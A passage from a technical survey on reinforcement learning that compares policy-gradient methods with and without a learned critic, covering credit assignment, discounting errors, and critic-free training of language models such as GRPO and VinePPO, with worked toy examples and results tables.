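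The disagreement is partly about words, because the two sides mean different things by "value". Bennett and colleagues mean learned action-values that a decision maker compares when choosing. Hayden and Niv define value more narrowly, as the worth of a single item on a scale common to all goods, and note that this is closer to the reward than to $V$. Fox and Loewenstein mean the expected return, including any estimate of it that guides learning.

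By that last definition, a REINFORCE agent does use value, though it may never hold a number close to the correct one. In the toy problem, the return after waiting is always 2.7 or 0, and the action-value is their average, 1.35. That average influences the policy over many updates, but the agent doesn't store it anywhere.

An agent can even avoid adding up returns. Rearranging the REINFORCE update gives

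$$\sum_t \gamma^t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) = \sum_k \gamma^k r_k \sum_{t \le k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t).$$

On the right-hand side, the agent keeps a running sum of the log-probability gradients, a simple form of eligibility trace, and multiplies each reward by this sum as it arrives. The total update is the same, but the agent never computes a return for any action and doesn't have to store the whole episode. Fox and Loewenstein mention variants with eligibility traces in a footnote and reply that one can still recover value from them mathematically. Their reply seems to stretch the word "representation" quite far, though this doesn't affect their point about the objective.

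In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) also separates the value an agent uses to decide from the value it uses to learn. He argues that the cumulative rewards in a policy-gradient method already serve as a common scale, since they determine how far each update raises or lowers an action's probability. He also argues that an optimal policy itself conveys information about value because its actions maximise expected value. This argument is weaker, since the juice example shows that the policy conveys very little of that information.

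A value-free agent can still maximise return, because "value-free" describes what the agent stores and consults, not what it optimises. Hayden and Niv themselves write that the actor-critic model learns reward-maximising policies under reasonable conditions.

### A critic can bias the update

The baseline proof applies when the agent only subtracts the critic's estimate from the return, but not when it bootstraps from the estimated value of the next state, because that value depends on the action.

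In the toy problem, an estimate of 0.5 for M instead of 1.5 makes waiting look worse than taking under one-step bootstrapping. The average gradient for waiting at $p = q = 0.5$ is then −0.1375 instead of 0.0875, so the agent learns to take the 1. Without a critic, the agent's gradient would point in the right direction on average.

More experience often corrects such an error, but not always. Suppose the critic receives the same inputs in M as in another state, which the agent visits equally often and which is worth −0.5. The best single estimate for the two states is 0.5, however much data from this policy the critic is trained on. Observed returns don't have this problem, because the return after visiting M contains the rewards that followed.

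*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) cites a result that bounds the error of a bootstrapped critic when the critic is a linear function of fixed features. If such a critic learns by one-step TD from the policy's own experience in a finite environment, then under standard conditions it converges, and its error is at most a multiple of the smallest error possible with those features. The multiple depends on the discount factor. Nonlinear critics such as neural networks have no general guarantee of this kind, and their TD estimates can diverge. Removing the critic may therefore bring the average update closer to the gradient of expected return, but it also makes the updates noisier.

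### The missing discount factor

A more common departure from the gradient, unrelated to critics, is to leave the factor $\gamma^t$ out of the REINFORCE update while keeping the discounting inside $G_t$.

The practical reason for dropping the factor is that the correct update would almost ignore what the agent did late in a long episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is about 0.007 at step 500. According to *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023), most modern policy-gradient methods drop it for stability and lower variance, and so lose the guarantees of following a gradient.

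One might hope that the simplified update is the gradient of some other sensible objective. Nota and Thomas proved that it need not be the gradient of anything. Their proof uses a problem with two decisions, and the argument works equally well in the toy problem. Let $x$ be the parameter for waiting in S and $y$ the parameter for finishing in M, and write $p'$ and $q'$ for the derivatives of $p$ and $q$ with respect to their own parameters. The two updates are then

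$$\text{with } \gamma^t: \;\big(p'(2.7q - 1),\; 2.7\,p\,q'\big), \qquad \text{without: } \;\big(p'(2.7q - 1),\; 3\,p\,q'\big).$$

If a pair like this is the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of its first component with respect to $y$ must equal the derivative of its second component with respect to $x$. With the factor, both derivatives are $2.7p'q'$. Without it, they are $2.7p'q'$ and $3p'q'$, so no function has this update as its gradient.

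Leaving out the factor does no harm in the toy problem. Each decision has its own parameter, so the omission only makes the step for M slightly larger, and the update still moves in a direction that increases the discounted return. The omission can cause problems when several states share parameters, as they do in a neural network. Nota and Thomas give an extreme example in which one parameter sets the probability of choosing A over B at two different decisions.

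| | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at the first decision | 1 | −1 |
| Reward at the second decision | −2 | 2 |
| Reward that follows the second decision | 100 | −100 |
| Total if the agent always makes this choice | 99 | −99 |

Let $\gamma = 0$. The discounted objective counts only the reward at the first decision, so A is better, as it is for the undiscounted total. Without the factor, the update counts the immediate rewards at both decisions equally. The first decision pushes the agent towards A and the second pushes it twice as hard towards B, so on average the agent moves towards always choosing B, the worst possible policy by either measure. With the factor, the second decision would have a weight of $\gamma^1 = 0$ and the agent would learn to choose A. A discount factor of zero is unusual, but Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist for $\gamma = 0.99$ in long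 problems.

They also checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight, including PPO, leave out the factor, and only one of the eight original papers points this out. The A3C and ACKTR papers incorrectly state that an expression without the factor is the gradient of the discounted return. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) also notes that researchers have often confused the two.

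The theorem applies to the plain update, summed over episodes from the current policy. Several of the eight algorithms add other terms or reuse old data, so the theorem doesn't show that all eight fail to optimise anything. PPO's clipped objective does have a gradient while its batch of data stays fixed. An update can also increase an objective without being its gradient, as in the toy problem. Methods without the factor work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas regard the precise reason as an open question. At $\gamma = 1$ the factor is always 1, so omitting it makes no difference.

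### Objectives other than the expected sum of rewards

If the designer cares about something other than the expected sum of rewards, the standard value function no longer measures success. Fox and Loewenstein point out that a policy-gradient method can still work, as long as the agent can score a whole episode. For any score $U$, the gradient of its average is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[U] = \mathbb{E}\Big[U \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

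and $U$ doesn't have to be a sum of rewards for individual steps.

Suppose the designer of the toy problem wants the agent to earn at least 1 as often as possible. An episode then scores 1 if the agent takes, or if it waits and finishes, and 0 if it waits and quits. At $p = q = 0.5$, waiting succeeds half the time and its average gradient is −0.125, so the agent at first learns to take the 1. A standard critic, trained on the rewards, would still value waiting at 1.35. Using it as a baseline would do no harm, but bootstrapping from it would push the agent towards waiting. To bootstrap safely, the designer would have to train a critic to predict the score instead, from a state that includes everything the score depends on.

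A critic-free method can therefore optimise some objectives that the standard value function doesn't describe. But it still needs one number for each episode, so it can't help a designer who declines to put two goods on a single scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of happiness and justice.

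## What happens to credit assignment without a critic?

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. An agent without a critic gets this right on average, because its updates average out to the policy gradient. But a single episode doesn't show which actions mattered, so each update also credits or blames many that made no difference. Longer episodes contain more of these actions, so the agent needs more episodes before the errors cancel.

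### Why noise grows with the length of an episode

Suppose an episode has $H$ steps and ends with a single reward $R$ between 0 and 1. The plain policy-gradient estimate from that episode is

$$\hat{g} = R \sum_{t=1}^{H} X_t, \qquad X_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t).$$

Each $X_t$ is the change in the parameters that makes the action at step $t$ more likely. In any state, $X_t$ averages to zero over the policy's choices, so the $X_t$ from different steps are uncorrelated. The mean squared length of their sum is therefore the sum of their mean squared lengths, as in a random walk. If $C$ is the most that one step can contribute to this sum, the variance of $\hat{g}$ is at most $CH$. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument and extends it to rewards that arrive at every step. If each reward is at most $r_{\max}$ in size and the agent credits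 every action with the total reward, the bound becomes $C r_{\max}^2 H^3$. One factor of $H$ comes from the number of actions and two from squaring the return.

An agent can reduce the variance of its gradient estimate by crediting each action only with the rewards that follow it, since the action can't have caused earlier ones. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) proves that with discounting, the bound on the variance then stays finite however long the episode is. The bound can still be large, because in long episodes it is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million at $\gamma = 0.99$. In effect, discounting replaces the length of the episode with $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps at that value of $\gamma$.

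Many of the rewards that follow an action may also be unrelated to it. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) analyses the extreme case, in which the steps are independent of each other. All the rewards from later steps are then noise, and a longer horizon adds more noise.

*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) avoids the sum over actions by using evolution strategies, which randomly perturb the policy's parameters and compare the resulting returns. This removes one source of variance that grows with episode length, but long tasks can still be harder if few of the perturbed policies succeed.

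### One mistake in a hundred steps

A delivery robot has 100 steps to bring a parcel to the top floor. It receives a reward of 1 at the end if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with no discounting. At every step it picks one of two actions with equal probability, but only the choice between the west door and the east door at step 40 affects whether it succeeds. The west door leads to a lift that works 90% of the time, and the east door to one that works 10% of the time. The robot reaches the lift at step 80. At the other 99 steps it only chooses which side of the corridor to drive on.

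The average return is 0.5. Suppose the robot takes the east door, finds the lift broken and fails. An agent that scores whole episodes subtracts the average from the return and gives all 100 actions a score of −0.5. This makes the robot less likely to take the east door, but also less likely to repeat the 99 harmless actions.

An accurate critic values every state before the door at 0.5, states behind the east door at 0.1, and states after the lift turns out to be broken at 0. The table compares the episode score with the step-by-step changes in value, which are the one-step TD errors. The last two columns show a lucky episode, in which the robot takes the east door and the lift works.

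| Step | Failure: episode score | Failure: change in value | Lucky success: episode score | Lucky success: change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–39 | −0.5 each | 0 | +0.5 each | 0 |
| 40 (east door) | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| 41–79 | −0.5 each | 0 | +0.5 each | 0 |
| 80 (lift) | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| 81–100 | −0.5 each | 0 | +0.5 each | 0 |

In the lucky episode, using the episode score makes the mistake more likely. The change in value at the door is −0.4 in both episodes, because the critic's estimate for the east corridor comes from many earlier trips and doesn't depend on how this trip ends. The action at step 80 gets the credit for the luck with the lift, though it didn't cause it either. But behind the east door the robot gets nine scores of −0.1 for every score of +0.9, so this error averages to zero.

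Wei and colleagues measure such noise with the "noise scale" $\nu$, the variance of the gradient estimate from one episode divided by the squared length of the average estimate. The longer task has the door at step 400 and the lift at step 800. If each of the robot's decisions has its own parameter, the noise scales are as follows:

| Score for each action | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
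| Return minus the average return | 155 | 1,560 |
| Return minus the exact value of the state ($\lambda = 1$) | 84 | 850 |
| One-step change in exact value ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A critic used only as a baseline nearly halves the noise here, but the noise still grows with the length of the task. Bootstrapping removes that growth, because an action's score no longer depends on what happens many steps later.

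Averaging over a batch of $B$ episodes reduces the noise. According to Wei and colleagues, the expected cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where $c$ is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would reach. A cosine of 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction. For an unbiased estimate $c$ is 1, so a batch as large as the noise scale gives a cosine of about 0.71, and one ten times as large gives about 0.95.

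A critic can reduce $\nu$, but bootstrapping from an inaccurate one can reduce $c$, and a larger batch doesn't correct that reduction. For instance, if the critic gave both corridors the same value, the change in value at the door would always be 0.

Wei and colleagues tested this account in two simulated tasks: Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, where it makes a flat two-legged robot run. The agent received its whole score at the end of each episode. When they lengthened the episodes from 5 to 200 steps, the noise scale of the critic-free estimate rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. Making episodes 40 times as long therefore multiplied the noise scale by 41 in Pendulum and 28 in HalfCheetah, which is close to the linear growth the bound allows.

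They also trained agents with both kinds of estimate, using batches of equal size. In Pendulum, the critic-free agent overtook the version of PPO that relied most on bootstrapping, but it needed larger batches as episodes got longer. It needed 4 episodes per batch when episodes lasted 5 steps, 256 when they lasted 25 steps and 65,536 when they lasted 200 steps. In HalfCheetah with 200-step episodes, two versions of PPO that bootstrapped less were still ahead of the critic-free agent at 65,536 episodes per batch.

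PPO with $\lambda = 1$ did almost exactly as well as the version that bootstrapped least, so the critic seems to have helped mainly as a baseline. But this critic was also given the reward accumulated before each action, and could subtract it. An agent that receives its rewards step by step can leave out past rewards without a critic, so the experiment may overstate what a critic adds in ordinary control tasks.

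### PPO against five critic-free variants

de Oliveira and colleagues compared PPO with five critic-free variants in five standard control tasks. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a cart, in Acrobot it swings up a two-part arm, and in MountainCarContinuous it rocks a car out of a valley. HalfCheetah and Humanoid are running and walking tasks with simulated robots.

All the agents used PPO's clipped objective, the same networks and the same learning rate. They differed in the baseline:

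- PPO used a learned critic and GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$.
- One variant had no baseline at all.
- Another subtracted a random number with the same mean and spread as the returns.
- A third subtracted a moving average of past returns.
- A fourth subtracted the average return of the current batch.
- GRPO subtracted the batch average and divided by the standard deviation.

De Oliveira and colleagues trained each agent for one million steps in eight parallel copies of the task and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

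PPO with its critic did substantially better than all five variants in every task except CartPole. The variants performed about equally well, so even a sensible average helped little more as a baseline than a random number. This may be because none of these baselines depends on the state.

In CartPole, the critic-free variants often beat PPO. de Oliveira and colleagues attribute this to the task's short horizon and simple dynamics. PPO often reached the maximum return of 500 and then quickly got worse, probably because it made too many updates. The researchers used default settings and did little tuning, so they warn that the result may understate PPO's performance.

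In HalfCheetah, no critic-free variant learned at all with a discount factor of $\gamma = 1$. GRPO learned with a lower discount factor, and de Oliveira and colleagues report the best results at about 0.9 to 0.95, although their list of tested values includes 0.95 but not 0.9. In most of the other tasks, 0.99 was often the best value, and $\gamma = 1$ did little harm.

Their explanation is that HalfCheetah was the only one of the five tasks in which an episode could not end early. When an episode ends because the agent falls over or reaches its goal, the total return clearly separates good episodes from bad ones. In HalfCheetah every episode runs to the time limit, so the effect of a good action is hard to see in the total. This plausibly explains why HalfCheetah was the worst case, but it is incomplete, because PPO also did better in three tasks that do have early termination.

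GRPO also did better with smaller groups, generally learning most with groups of 8 episodes, even though larger groups give a more precise average. Part of the reason is that smaller groups allow more updates for the same number of steps, but the pattern largely persisted when de Oliveira and colleagues compared agents after equal numbers of updates. They suspect the cause is how they formed the groups. Each group mixed unrelated episodes from different starting states, so a high return could reflect an easy start, whereas a language model's answers to one prompt all start from the same place.

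PPO and the critic-free variants differed in more than the critic. PPO used $\gamma = 0.99$ and updated after every 128 steps in each copy of the task, while the variants used $\gamma = 1$ and updated only after whole episodes. An episode of HalfCheetah normally lasts 1,000 steps, so in a million steps PPO had about 977 rounds of updates and the variants about 125. A separate test of PPO with short and full-length rollouts found that bootstrapping was essential in HalfCheetah, helpful in Acrobot and harmful in CartPole. But longer rollouts also mean fewer updates, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping.

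### Critic-free control with more data

Two other studies had more success without a critic. *Group Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) and *GR2PO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) score each action by comparing the discounted return from that step onwards with the returns from the same time step in parallel episodes. Actions in the same episode can therefore have different scores, and rewards from before an action don't count towards its score.

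| Study and task | Amount of experience | Critic-free return | PPO return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 200 rounds, 4 parallel copies | 1,032 | 1,346 |
| Chen and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 200 rounds, 128 parallel copies | 2,774 | 1,517 |
| Wang and colleagues, Ant | 80 million steps | 6,335 | 6,610 |
| Wang and colleagues, Walker2d | 80 million steps | 5,024 | 5,965 |
| Wang and colleagues, Humanoid | 400 million steps | 8,331 | 9,484 |

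These results count against the claim that long control tasks require a critic, but they don't show that dropping it has no drawbacks. Chen and colleagues found that for a fixed number of steps, fewer parallel copies and more rounds of updates generally worked better, so their critic-free agent won where simulation was plentiful. Wang and colleagues used 80 to 400 times as many steps as de Oliveira and colleagues, and their agent still scored 4% to 16% below PPO, though it finished training sooner than PPO on Walker2d and Humanoid.

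An average for each time step is also a crude value estimate, which depends on the time but ignores the state. Chen and colleagues went further and averaged the returns of similar states, and they report that learning suffers when the groups of states are too fine or too coarse. If every state had its own average, the agent would have a table of Monte Carlo values and would in effect be using a critic again.

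### Eligibility traces

An older way to carry credit back over many steps is the eligibility trace, a running record of which states the agent has visited recently. In the learning algorithm TD($\lambda$), each state has a trace $e(s)$, which rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ at every step. When a TD error $\delta_t$ occurs, the agent updates all its value estimates at once:

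$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\,e(s).$$

Suppose the delivery robot's estimates are all 0 when it first succeeds. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and no discounting, the state just before the reward has a trace of 1, while the state at the door, 60 steps earlier, has a trace of $0.9^{60}$, or about 0.002, so its estimate hardly changes. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the door's trace is about 0.55, but so many other states also get credit that the update is nearly as noisy as a Monte Carlo update.

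*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) objects that such methods use time as a proxy for relevance. Recent actions are often the relevant ones, but the robot's most important choice came 60 steps before the reward. TD($\lambda$) still learns a value function, unlike REINFORCE with eligibility traces.

### Redistributing the return

One way to handle delayed rewards is to try to move them earlier. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) redistributes an episode's return over its steps so that each action receives its reward immediately. The best policies stay the same as long as the new rewards add up to the original return in every episode.

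In the best possible redistribution, the expected reward at each step is the difference between two consecutive action-values,

$$\mathbb{E}[r'_t] = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),$$

where $r'_t$ is the new reward. For the delivery robot's failed trip, this gives 0.5 at the first step, −0.4 at the east door and −0.1 after it finds the lift broken, which add up to 0. No action then affects the expected sum of the rewards after its own, so the agent can learn from immediate rewards alone.

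Because the action-values are unknown, RUDDER trains a recurrent neural network, which processes an episode one step at a time, to predict the final return at every step. The change from one prediction to the next becomes the new reward, and a correction at the end makes the new rewards add up to the original return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that the network's function is neither a value function nor an action-value function, because it predicts the return from the whole sequence of states and actions. But a critic provides something very close to a running prediction of the final return, so RUDDER seems to keep the value estimate in another form.

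In one test, only the first two of an agent's 20 moves mattered. The best opening lost 50 points immediately but gained 150 at the end, while any other opening gained 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the best opening much faster than Q-learning with eligibility traces.

The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, which kept a critic for the redistributed rewards. The combination had higher final scores than PPO alone in 29 games and lower scores in 23. The gains were considerable in four games they had selected because the rewards are delayed, such as Bowling. They also note that RUDDER may not help when rewards are not delayed, that its network has trouble with very long sequences, and that the network's errors can create misleading rewards.

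Later methods drop the running prediction. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two of them. One fits a reward to each state and action so that their sum matches the return, and the other spreads the return evenly over all the steps. Both estimate rewards rather than values, though an agent can still train a critic on those rewards.

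### Hindsight credit assignment

A value function predicts the outcome from the action. Harutyunyan and colleagues reverse the question and ask how likely it is, given the outcome, that the agent took this action. Let $h(a|s,z)$ be the probability that the agent chose action $a$ in state $s$, given that the return from there was $z$. The advantage is then

$$A^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a|s)}{h(a|s,z)}\right) z\right],$$

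where the average is over the returns that follow the action.

The delivery robot takes the east door half the time, but only 10% of its successful trips go through it. A success after the east door scores $1 - 0.5/0.1 = -4$, and a failure scores 0 because the return is 0. One in ten trips through the east door succeeds, so the average score for taking it is −0.4, which is the correct advantage. At the other 99 steps, the outcome does not depend on the robot's action, so $h$ equals $\pi$ and the score is 0. The noise scale is about 4.6 for a task of any length, compared with 155 for the episode score on a 100-step task.

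This version learns $h$ by supervised learning from examples of actions and the returns that followed them, without training a value function. A value is still implicit in the method, because the average of $z\,\pi/h$ over the returns after any action equals $V^\pi(s)$. Another version uses later states instead of the return to judge whether an action was relevant. It needs a learned value function to estimate the rewards beyond the last step collected, and a model of the immediate reward.

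Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions only on small problems designed to make credit assignment hard. In one, the first choice decided the final reward, but the states in between looked the same and gave random rewards. One-step and few-step bootstrapping can fail here for the same reason as in the two corridors. The version based on later states handled the noise best. The version based on returns did no better than an ordinary policy gradient, because it had to learn the distribution of the noisy returns.

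The formula is also sensitive to errors in $h$. If the robot estimated that 5% of successful trips used the east door instead of 10%, a success there would score −9 and the estimated advantage would be −0.9, more than twice the true size. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) addresses the difficulty of estimating this ratio in deep reinforcement learning. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers how an agent can learn the hindsight probabilities from limited data and how to add a value baseline to the method.

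## Why did language-model training drop the critic, and what did that cost?

In most of the control tasks above, an agent without a critic needed far more experience or ended with a lower return. Language-model developers largely stopped training critics anyway, and their models kept improving. Text generation is an unusually easy setting for critic-free methods, and the critics they dropped were often poor, so losing them did little harm. Recent experiments, so far only on small models, suggest that a better critic would have been worth keeping.

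### What is different about language models

A language model's state is the prompt plus the tokens it has written so far, and its action is the next token. That token fully determines the next state, so the environment adds no randomness when the model simply writes an answer. A single reward comes at the end, usually from a reward model that imitates human preferences or from a verifier, a program that checks the final answer. Without discounting, every token in the answer therefore has the same return.

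A pretrained language model can also solve some of the problems in its training set from the start, whereas a robot's policy typically begins with random movements. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) argue in *VinePPO* that computation is better used to collect more episodes when the policy is random, but to make each update more accurate when the policy is already capable.

Finally, a developer can sample many answers to the same prompt and compare them. The developer can also return to any point within an answer by having the model continue from the partial text. Standard simulators for control tasks only allow a reset to the start of an episode.

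### From PPO to RLOO and GRPO

When developers first trained language models on human feedback, they generally used PPO. Venkatraman and colleagues describe the usual critic then as a copy of the language model that outputs a single number, the predicted return, instead of the next token. In 2024, RLOO and GRPO replaced this second model with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, made critic-free training popular.

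Language-model training dropped the critic partly to save memory. *RC-GRPO* (2026) reports that GRPO needs about half the memory of training with a separate critic. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Kazemnejad and colleagues put the critic at 112 GB (16 bytes per parameter), including the data its optimiser stores, which is more than an 80 GB graphics processor can hold. With a critic, developers also have to write and maintain software that trains two models together.

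Critics were also hard to train well. *GRPO-λ* (2025) points out that a critic gets only one binary signal, at the end of each answer, and has to learn from it to estimate the value of thousands of unfinished texts. PPO also had a reputation for becoming unstable on long answers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, attribute this instability to how PPO updates the policy. They reviewed 74 of their own training runs on mathematics, and counted a run as failed if the policy's randomness collapsed or grew out of control. Of the 29 runs that made several updates on each batch of answers, 23 failed. Of the 45 that made a single update, 8 failed, and none of those 8 was ordinary PPO with a verifier. The runs also differed in starting model, length limit and reward, so this evidence is only suggestive.

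The choice of $\lambda$ may have made critics look worse than they were. In GAE, the final reward reaches an action $l$ tokens earlier with a weight of $\lambda^l$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of about 0.006, so the early part of a long answer learns almost entirely from the critic's estimates. Venkatraman and colleagues note that DeepSeek's report on R1 compares only 0.95 and 1. They tried $\lambda = 0.999888$, which a search over a few round values would miss. This setting gives the final reward a weight of 40% at the first token of an 8,192-token answer, and it produced clearly higher rewards than $\lambda = 1$.

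Using groups of answers has its own drawbacks. Training must wait for the slowest answer in each group, and every extra answer to one prompt uses computation that could have gone to a new prompt. The group's average reward is also noisy. If a model solves a problem half the time, the RLOO baseline from a group of 8 has a standard error of 0.19, and doubling the group to 16 only reduces this to 0.13.

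### Can a critic tell a good step from a bad one?

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether PPO's critic estimates value accurately. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and chose intermediate points in its answers. From each point they sampled 256 continuations and treated the share that reached the right answer as the true value. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the best one.

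For most of training, the critic did about as well as random guessing, which would be right one time in five. Later, it improved only slightly. Its errors grew towards the end of an answer, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied.

This critic was not obviously undertrained, since its explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. But a critic can score that high without distinguishing between the steps of an answer. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and a model solves 95% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. A critic that predicts 0.95 at every step of an easy problem and 0.05 at every step of a hard one has an explained variance of 0.81.

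Li, Li and colleagues later found this pattern in a critic they had trained on about 563,000 answers marked by a verifier. They showed it the beginnings of 1,024 answers and measured how often it ranked one that would turn out right above one that would turn out wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Tokens shown to the critic | Answers to any problems | Answers to the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
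| 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 2,048 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

After 256 tokens, the critic's estimates reflected how hard a problem was but hardly distinguished good attempts from bad ones. A group average already measures the problem's difficulty, so this critic added little to it early in an answer.

### Estimating values by sampling continuations

VinePPO, the method that Kazemnejad and colleagues propose, keeps PPO but replaces the critic with sampling. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy writes $K$ separate continuations, and their average reward is the value estimate:

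$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k.$$

The advantage of a step is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it, and every token in the step gets this advantage. If 3 of 9 continuations succeed before a step and 7 of 9 succeed after it, the step's advantage is 0.44. The estimates are noisy (with $K = 9$ continuations, each has a standard error of up to 0.17) but unbiased, even at $K = 1$. The continuations are used only to estimate values, not to train the policy directly.

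VinePPO therefore has no critic but does estimate values partway through an answer, which GRPO and RLOO don't.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO, GRPO and RLOO on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, using models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in every case, with a larger lead on the harder problems. Its updates took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the small model and two thirds for the large one. Accuracy rose as the number of continuations, $K$, increased from 1 to 3 to 9.

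PPO and VinePPO used the same settings, which the researchers had tuned for PPO, and differed only in how they estimated values. The comparison is therefore good evidence that poor value estimates were limiting PPO's performance. It also shows that assigning credit to individual steps matters in language models, even though methods that don't do this perform well. However, the number of continuations VinePPO needs grows with the number of steps, and generating them takes a lot of compute when answers run to tens of thousands of tokens.

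### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that a critic can miss a decisive step because its predictions hardly change within an answer. When they estimated true values by sampling continuations, as in VinePPO, the values often jumped from one step to the next, but the critic's predictions stayed nearly level and sometimes moved the wrong way. They call this value flattening. It also appeared in FrozenLake, a simple maze game, and got worse as they enlarged the maze.

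Part of their explanation concerns the critic's training target. With a single final reward $R$ and $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the target at every one of the answer's $T$ tokens is the same $R$. Let $v_t$ be the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar{v}$ the average prediction over the answer. Writing each error as $v_t - R = (v_t - \bar{v}) + (\bar{v} - R)$ and squaring it gives

$$\frac{(v_1-R)^2 + \cdots + (v_T-R)^2}{T} = (\bar{v}-R)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(v_1,\dots,v_T).$$

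The cross term disappears because the deviations from $\bar{v}$ add up to zero. The first term on the right measures how far the average prediction is from the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so the loss penalises any variation among them.

Suppose a model finds the right substitution halfway through a correct answer, and the critic predicts 0.5 before it and 0.9 after it. The critic's mean squared error against the final reward of 1 is 0.13, of which 0.09 comes from the average prediction of 0.7 and 0.04 from the variance of the predictions. Predicting 0.7 throughout would reduce the loss on this answer to 0.09.

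However, the identity doesn't show that a flat critic is best overall. If answers with the substitution succeed 90% of the time, predicting 0.9 after the substitution gives an average squared error of 0.09, while predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. With enough varied data, the critic should therefore learn the jump. The penalty can do lasting harm only when the critic has too little data or learns from it badly.

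Neighbouring states differ by a single token, so training on each one moves the critic's parameters in almost the same direction. Training on all of them repeats nearly the same update thousands of times, which may pull the critic's predictions for those states together.

As a remedy, Sparse PPO (SP³O) applies the critic's loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, plus 95% if the answer is long. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and the policy's objective stays the same. Li, Yan and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and tested them on seven benchmarks of mathematics and six of general reasoning.

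| Model and benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| 4B, general reasoning | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| 8B, mathematics | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| 8B, general reasoning | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

GRPO beat ordinary PPO in three of the four comparisons, so on these figures dropping a standard critic caused almost no loss in performance and sometimes improved it. GRPO scored 1.5 to 6.3 points lower than SP³O, but the gap was much smaller for the larger model.

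The reason SP³O works is less clear. Three positions chosen at random gave 36.6% on mathematics with the smaller model, slightly worse than PPO, even though the variance penalty also applied to only three predictions. Three evenly spaced positions gave about 45%, so spacing and coverage of the whole answer seem to matter more than the penalty. Without the extra position near the end, the share of repetitive answers rose from 1% to 18%.

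Li, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a flat critic doesn't change the average policy gradient, since at $\lambda = 1$ it serves only as a baseline. The critic's errors can still change the gradient estimated from a finite batch. When PPO makes several updates on the same data, those errors can also change which tokens clipping affects.

### Giving the critic the answer

Venkatraman and colleagues tried to improve the critic by giving it information that the policy doesn't have. Their privileged value function takes the unfinished answer as input, along with either a reference solution or the other answers to the same prompt and their rewards.

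Giving the critic extra information leaves the policy's objective unchanged, for the same reason that any baseline does, as long as the information doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to choose, given the preceding text. A reference solution and separately sampled answers meet this condition, but the answer's own later tokens and final reward do not. A critic that received the final reward could predict it exactly, and every advantage would be zero.

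The four experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model. In two, the model worked on generated puzzles from Reasoning Gym. In the third, it predicted the inputs or outputs of short programs, and in the fourth, it played Sudoku, filling in one cell per turn. All four used $\lambda = 1$, so the critic could help only by reducing noise.

| Task | Answers per prompt | What the privileged critic received | Ordinary critic compared with group average |
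|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 1 | Correct answer | No group to average |
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | Correct answer | Better |
| Program prediction | 4 | The other three answers and their rewards | Slightly worse |
| Sudoku | 4 | Solved grid | Worse |

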